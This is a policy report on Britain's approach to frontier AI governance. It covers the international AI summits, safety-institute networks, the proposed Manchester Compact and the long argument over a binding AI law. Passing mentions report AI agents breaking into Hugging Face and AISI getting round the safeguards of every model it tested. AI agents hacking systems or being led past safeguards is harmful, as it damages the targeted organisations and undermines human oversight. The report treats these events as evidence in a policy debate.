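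Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. One of the first 16, Zhipu AI, was Chinese, as were two that joined later. The commitments went further than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley, and outsiders could at least check whether a framework existed. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them. The deadline for publishing was the Paris summit of February 2025, and about a dozen companies had published a framework by shortly after it. British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the commitments.

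In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes. CSIS had counted the British and American institutes among Bletchley's major tangible outcomes, and other countries had begun to copy them. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, and China was not part of it. Members run joint tests and try to agree on methods, so that results from one country are meaningful in another. In December 2025 the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became its coordinator.

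The French hosts of the Paris meeting called it the AI Action Summit and shifted most of the attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. This criticism was fair, because the statement contained little about the dangers that had filled the agenda at Bletchley. But refusing to sign harmed Britain diplomatically, because it had started the summits and was now rejecting their main agreement alongside an American government that objected to regulation as such. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned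 that Britain was damaging its credibility. Three days later ministers also took the word "safety" out of AISI's name.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from Bletchley's focus on frontier risk. It drew enormous crowds and dealt mainly with how poorer countries could share in AI's benefits. More than 80 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its voluntary declaration, a much broader agreement than Bletchley's.

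Britain therefore kept only part of the convening role. Turning the summit into a series meant handing it to other hosts and giving up control of the agenda, and by 2025 Britain could not get AI safety back to the top. It kept a larger role in the technical work, since AISI provides the secretariat for the Bengio report and Britain coordinates the network of institutes. Experts from many countries still work together through both. Their governments were becoming more divided, however, and Brookings, an American think tank, called its July briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

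### The Manchester Compact

Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to get national leaders discussing frontier AI risk again. He announced the plan to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and that he compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

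On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

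The guardrails on openness and independent checks are the most concrete. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency", whereas a standard on incident reporting could specify what a company must report, to whom and how fast. The guardrail on control is harder, since AISI's directors had just warned Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques. An agreement between governments that people should be able to step in would not make it technically possible.

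Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives the target as the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. A year is a long time at the current pace of AI development. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

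The comparison with 2008 is only partly encouraging. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, had a banking collapse that focused leaders' attention and an American president who wanted a deal. Burnham faces Trump, who told the same UN assembly, hours before Burnham spoke, that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, relayed a Politico analysis that also listed Chinese ambitions, divisions inside the British government and a tight timetable as obstacles.

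American opposition may leave a little room for the Compact. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026), Stan reported that Washington was pressing G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee the technology. The Compact as Burnham has described it would not need a new body, because each government could apply the principles through its own institutions. Washington is also willing to work with Britain directly. Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) that Burnham used his UN speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. But the G20 cannot compel its members, and a principle that the American government declines to apply would reach OpenAI and Anthropic only where they do business in other countries.

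Britain could still bring other countries together if the big powers stay out. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Such a group could share tests and coordinate what it asks of companies that want to sell in its markets, but it would have much less control over what those companies build.

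In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to take part. AISI's finding that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind in hacking supports him. An agreement that bound only American developers might not delay a dangerous ability for long, and one without them would leave out most of the companies at the frontier.

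## Binding rules: the decision not to legislate

On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said at the Royal Society in London that Britain's answer to the risks of AI was "not to rush to regulate". In June he had offered the country as the home of AI safety regulation, but he had never proposed a law, so the October speech did not reverse his policy. It did make clear to anyone who had taken the June offer literally that he did not want a law yet.

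### Sunak's reasons for waiting

Sunak argued against legislating partly on the principle that government should start from a presumption in favour of innovation. He also asked how ministers could "write laws that make sense" for something they did not yet fully understand, and said they would first build the ability to test models. He said the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". That is a good argument for a public testing body, which he launched the following week, but it also supports a law, since companies that cannot be trusted to assess their own models should probably not decide whether to submit them for testing.

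The King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's bills for the coming session of Parliament, included a bill on self-driving vehicles but none on frontier AI. Its only commitment on AI in general was that Britain would continue to lead international discussions. An election had to take place by January 2025, so Sunak had missed his last realistic chance to pass an AI law. Later that month Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI authority and make companies appoint a responsible AI officer. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election.

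On 6 February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. Ministers kept the plan of leaving AI to existing regulators, gave those regulators £10 million to improve their skills, and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. They also conceded that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI, once it understood the risks better. For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, they would consider binding rules if:

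- existing protections were no longer adequate;
- they had found a targeted way to reduce the risks;
- they were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- they were confident that a law would not unduly harm innovation and competition.

Each of these is reasonable to ask before passing a law. But ministers had to be satisfied on every point, they alone would judge whether the conditions were met, and they set no date to review the decision. In April 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had begun to draft legislation for the most powerful models. Sunak called the election in May, before any bill appeared.

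### The case for an early law

One of the strongest warnings came from the House of Commons science committee, chaired by Greg Clark, a former Conservative business secretary. In August 2023 it asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the November King's Speech. The MPs listed 12 challenges of governing AI, from bias and copyright to existential risk, but their main argument was about timing. They warned that if Britain missed that session, it might go three years without new AI legislation, while other places, above all the European Union, wrote rules that became the standard and were hard to displace. They thought a bill would help Sunak's bid to make Britain a leader in AI regulation. The delay now looks slightly longer than they estimated.

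In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined what protection people in Britain had when an AI system harmed them. It found that large parts of the economy had no regulator responsible for AI, or only patchy coverage. In recruitment, for example, a rejected applicant might have rights under equality and data protection law, but would first have to discover that an algorithm had made the decision and then find someone able to investigate it. The institute also wanted developers of large general-purpose models to be legally required to report to government, and doubted that Britain could lead internationally without credible domestic rules.

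Those gaps remained three years later. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights listed a lack of transparency, difficulty in tracing the cause of a harm, weak remedies and a fragmented set of regulators. According to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026), they wanted a new AI safety law and an oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole AI supply chain.

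Britain's position, which rested on five principles and a set of promises, looked weakest in comparison with the EU's. The EU agreed its AI Act in December 2023, and the law came into force the following August. It bans a few uses of AI outright and puts duties on others, such as software that sorts job applications. Since August 2025 it has also covered the developers of general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access to the model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order it to withdraw the model.

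The EU's AI Act does not require a public body to test a model before release, whereas AISI was doing so by late 2024 with the companies' consent. A power to demand a model is of little use to a regulator without staff who can examine it. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk uses, which suggests that Britain's worry about legislating too early was partly justified. Still, if a company refuses a request, European officials have a legal remedy that British officials lack.

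### How the argument for waiting has aged

Sunak argued that a law written in 2023 would probably be wrong or soon out of date, and parts of that argument have held up well. In 2023 most lawmakers turned to the computing power used in training as their measure of risk, an idea the white paper had also floated. From 2024, developers made large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which a limit on training does not capture. A bill drafted with chatbots in mind might also have done little to cover agents like the ones that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026).

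But this is an argument against detailed technical rules, and much of what the critics wanted was simpler. Parliament could require developers to give AISI a model before launch, or to report serious incidents, without knowing which abilities will prove dangerous. A government learns about the risks through such duties. In 2023 there was also a practical objection, that the state had hardly anyone to do the testing, but this no longer applied by the end of 2024.

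Testing has also made it harder to argue that the risks are too poorly understood to legislate. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined for its 2025 report, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI tools had since beaten AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. On the conditions set in February 2024, there is fairly strong evidence that existing protections are inadequate and that voluntary measures do not bind everyone, since Google shared a major model with AISI only after releasing it. A duty to provide access would be a targeted measure, and AISI has no existing power that could serve the same purpose. Ministers now rest most of their case on a version of the remaining condition, which concerns innovation and competition.

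### Was Sunak too close to the companies?

Some critics had a less charitable explanation for the lack of a law. On the evening of 2 November 2023, after the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London. Musk had founded an AI company, xAI, that year, so he had a stake in any regulation, as Hassabis had in June. Reporters could watch but not ask questions, and some of them thought the prime minister had acted like an eager chat-show host. It was Musk who compared government to a referee and said that having one was a good thing.

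By Sunak's own account, the companies shaped his agenda. In Brad Smith's podcast episode *AI's Mythos Moment*, recorded about 30 months after Bletchley, Sunak traced the summit to the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, where the three chief executives told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and would bring new risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his team the next day that they had to do something. The companies deserve credit for giving the warning, but it also meant that Sunak first heard the problem described by the people with the most to lose from strict rules.

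Suspicion grew in October 2025, when it emerged that Sunak, still an MP, had taken paid advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, the watchdog for former ministers' jobs, had considered both. Its letter on the Anthropic post, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), records that he met the company once while in office, as part of a group, and made no decision specific to it. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward. It was more concerned about influence, because Sunak's policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic" and he was joining it during an intense debate about how to regulate AI.

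The committee therefore set conditions. For two years from the day he left office, Sunak could not lobby the British government or start any contact with it on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on British government contracts. He could advise the company only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could not use privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. The conditions on his work for Microsoft were similar.

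These were real restrictions, but most were temporary. Sunak left Downing Street in July 2024, so the two-year limits expired in July 2026, just as the argument over a British AI law was intensifying. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as an MP he is subject to a separate ban on paid lobbying. The watchdog could only advise, and the government closed it in the same month that his posts became public.

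None of this shows that Sunak held back a law to please a future employer. Anthropic approached him only after he had stepped down as Conservative leader, according to the committee's letter, and two Labour prime ministers without such jobs have also declined to pass a frontier AI law. The simpler explanation is that successive governments wanted AI investment and thought a law might deter it. Critics should worry more about that motive than about Sunak's pay, because no appointments watchdog can address it.

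### Sunak looks back

Sunak does not regret the decision. He told Smith, Microsoft's president, that Bletchley had struck "the right balance", and that governments which get new technology wrong are often "too heavy handed, too top down". He thought the most important outcome was that governments would build the expertise to evaluate models and companies would share them before deployment. Most of the leading companies took much longer to share their models than this suggests. His example of responsible caution in 2026 was Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to give defenders time to repair software flaws. The example was fair, but Anthropic limited the release voluntarily, and no British law would have prevented a wider one.

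In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak said he wished he had "spoken to the country more" about the coming change and how to make it work for families and public services. He said a prime minister can drive only a handful of personal priorities through the system, and AI ought to be one of the top three. He had become more worried about jobs, because AI was spreading so fast and through so many occupations at once that people might lose work before new kinds of work appeared. He thought Labour was broadly doing the right things.

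Elliott described Sunak as "paid to keep the regulators at bay", which goes further than the watchdog's letter, in which the Anthropic post is an internal advisory role with no lobbying. But Sunak's language about regulation has changed. In June 2023 he wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation. Three years later he told Elliott that if the public went on distrusting AI, its benefits would be lost because "it will either be regulated or banned or just not adopted".

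### Labour's promise

Labour fought the 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was narrower and more practical than a general AI law, and close to what Clark's committee had wanted. In Keir Starmer's first King's Speech, that July, the government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the following year to make the companies' testing commitments binding.

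No such bill followed. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June, Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered AI and copyright, which meant waiting at least another parliamentary session. Copyright was then the most bitterly contested part of British AI policy, so combining the two issues risked leaving both without legislation. By the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a call from ControlAI, a campaign group, for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

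Labour did legislate against particular abuses, notably the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. Ministers find that sort of law much easier because the harm is plain, the offender is often in Britain, and no company is likely to withdraw its best model in protest.

The pressure increased after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. On 23 September Kanishka Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied having written to cabinet colleagues about AI regulation. Two weeks later, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI rules while struggling to agree how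 far they should go, or even which risks they should address.

### The measures of 12 October 2026

Narayan's own position became clearer that month, when he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He explained his reasoning on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, made the difference. He argued that a government therefore needs expert institutions as well as laws, and gave AISI as a modern example. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he added.

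The history is well chosen but does not quite support him. An Act of Parliament created the factory inspectors and gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent. AISI has more inspectors than they had, but it has no such right.

Most of what Narayan announced that day needed no legislation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, his statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and he extended the programme. Officials would plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders check developers' claims about their systems. His advice to companies that could not adequately control the risks was "do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing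 AI risks*, 2026), but he had no power to order this. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, treated the package as a large one, while Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, asked whether it went far enough. The package offered substantial protection for government computers but required almost nothing of the people who build the models.

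The exception was a possible change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water from cyberattack. Narayan said ministers were considering how it could also deal with AI, including loss of control and the reporting of near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

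Accounts of that amendment differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for government to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both could be right, because the effect of a loosely worded power depends on the regulations ministers make under it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The new clause, added late to a bill on another subject, may turn out to be the closest Britain has come to writing a frontier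 AI power into a bill.

### Two demands for a law, and the government's refusal

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. It opened an inquiry by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to the companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. The MPs, most of them Labour, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. Among these, AISI has no right to see models, companies have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee also examined issues that Sunak's plan had hardly touched, such as how companies use powerful models internally before release and how whistleblowers are protected.

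It proposed several kinds of law to work together, including a duty on AI developers to prevent harm. That duty would partly answer Sunak's old objection, since Parliament would set the goal and developers would have to work out how to meet it as the technology changed. It would also leave companies, and eventually judges, to argue over how much prevention is enough. The committee also acknowledged a larger difficulty, that American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced models beyond the reach of British law.

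Some campaigners would go further and stop the most dangerous work. A proposed bill would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would apply before anyone built such a system, whereas testing may reveal a dangerous ability only after someone has built it. But the bill's drafters would have to define superintelligence before any example exists, and precisely enough for a court to apply the definition. A ban in Britain would also leave the leading American and Chinese developers free to continue at home, so its main value for now would be as a model for other countries or for a treaty.

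Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea of a new frontier AI law in a BBC interview on 6 December. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. Constantin reported that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He feared that a legal step would lead Britain to lose access to the frontier models. Officials reportedly also worried that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. Days earlier, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

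Sunak said that Britain did not know enough to legislate, whereas Reynolds argues that it is not powerful enough, which more research will not change. Reynolds's argument has some merit, because AISI had lost access to new models for a time that autumn at the request of the White House, and a company might well launch late in Britain to avoid a burdensome rule.

But he probably overstates the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all continue to sell their models in the EU, under a law with heavy fines. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so even individual American states have been able to pass them. Britain lacks the EU's large market and, unlike California, is not where the companies are based. But a British law requiring much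 the same incident reports would add little to their costs and give them little reason to leave. Requiring them to hand over every new model before launch would be riskier. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Ministers have yet to find out what terms the companies would accept.
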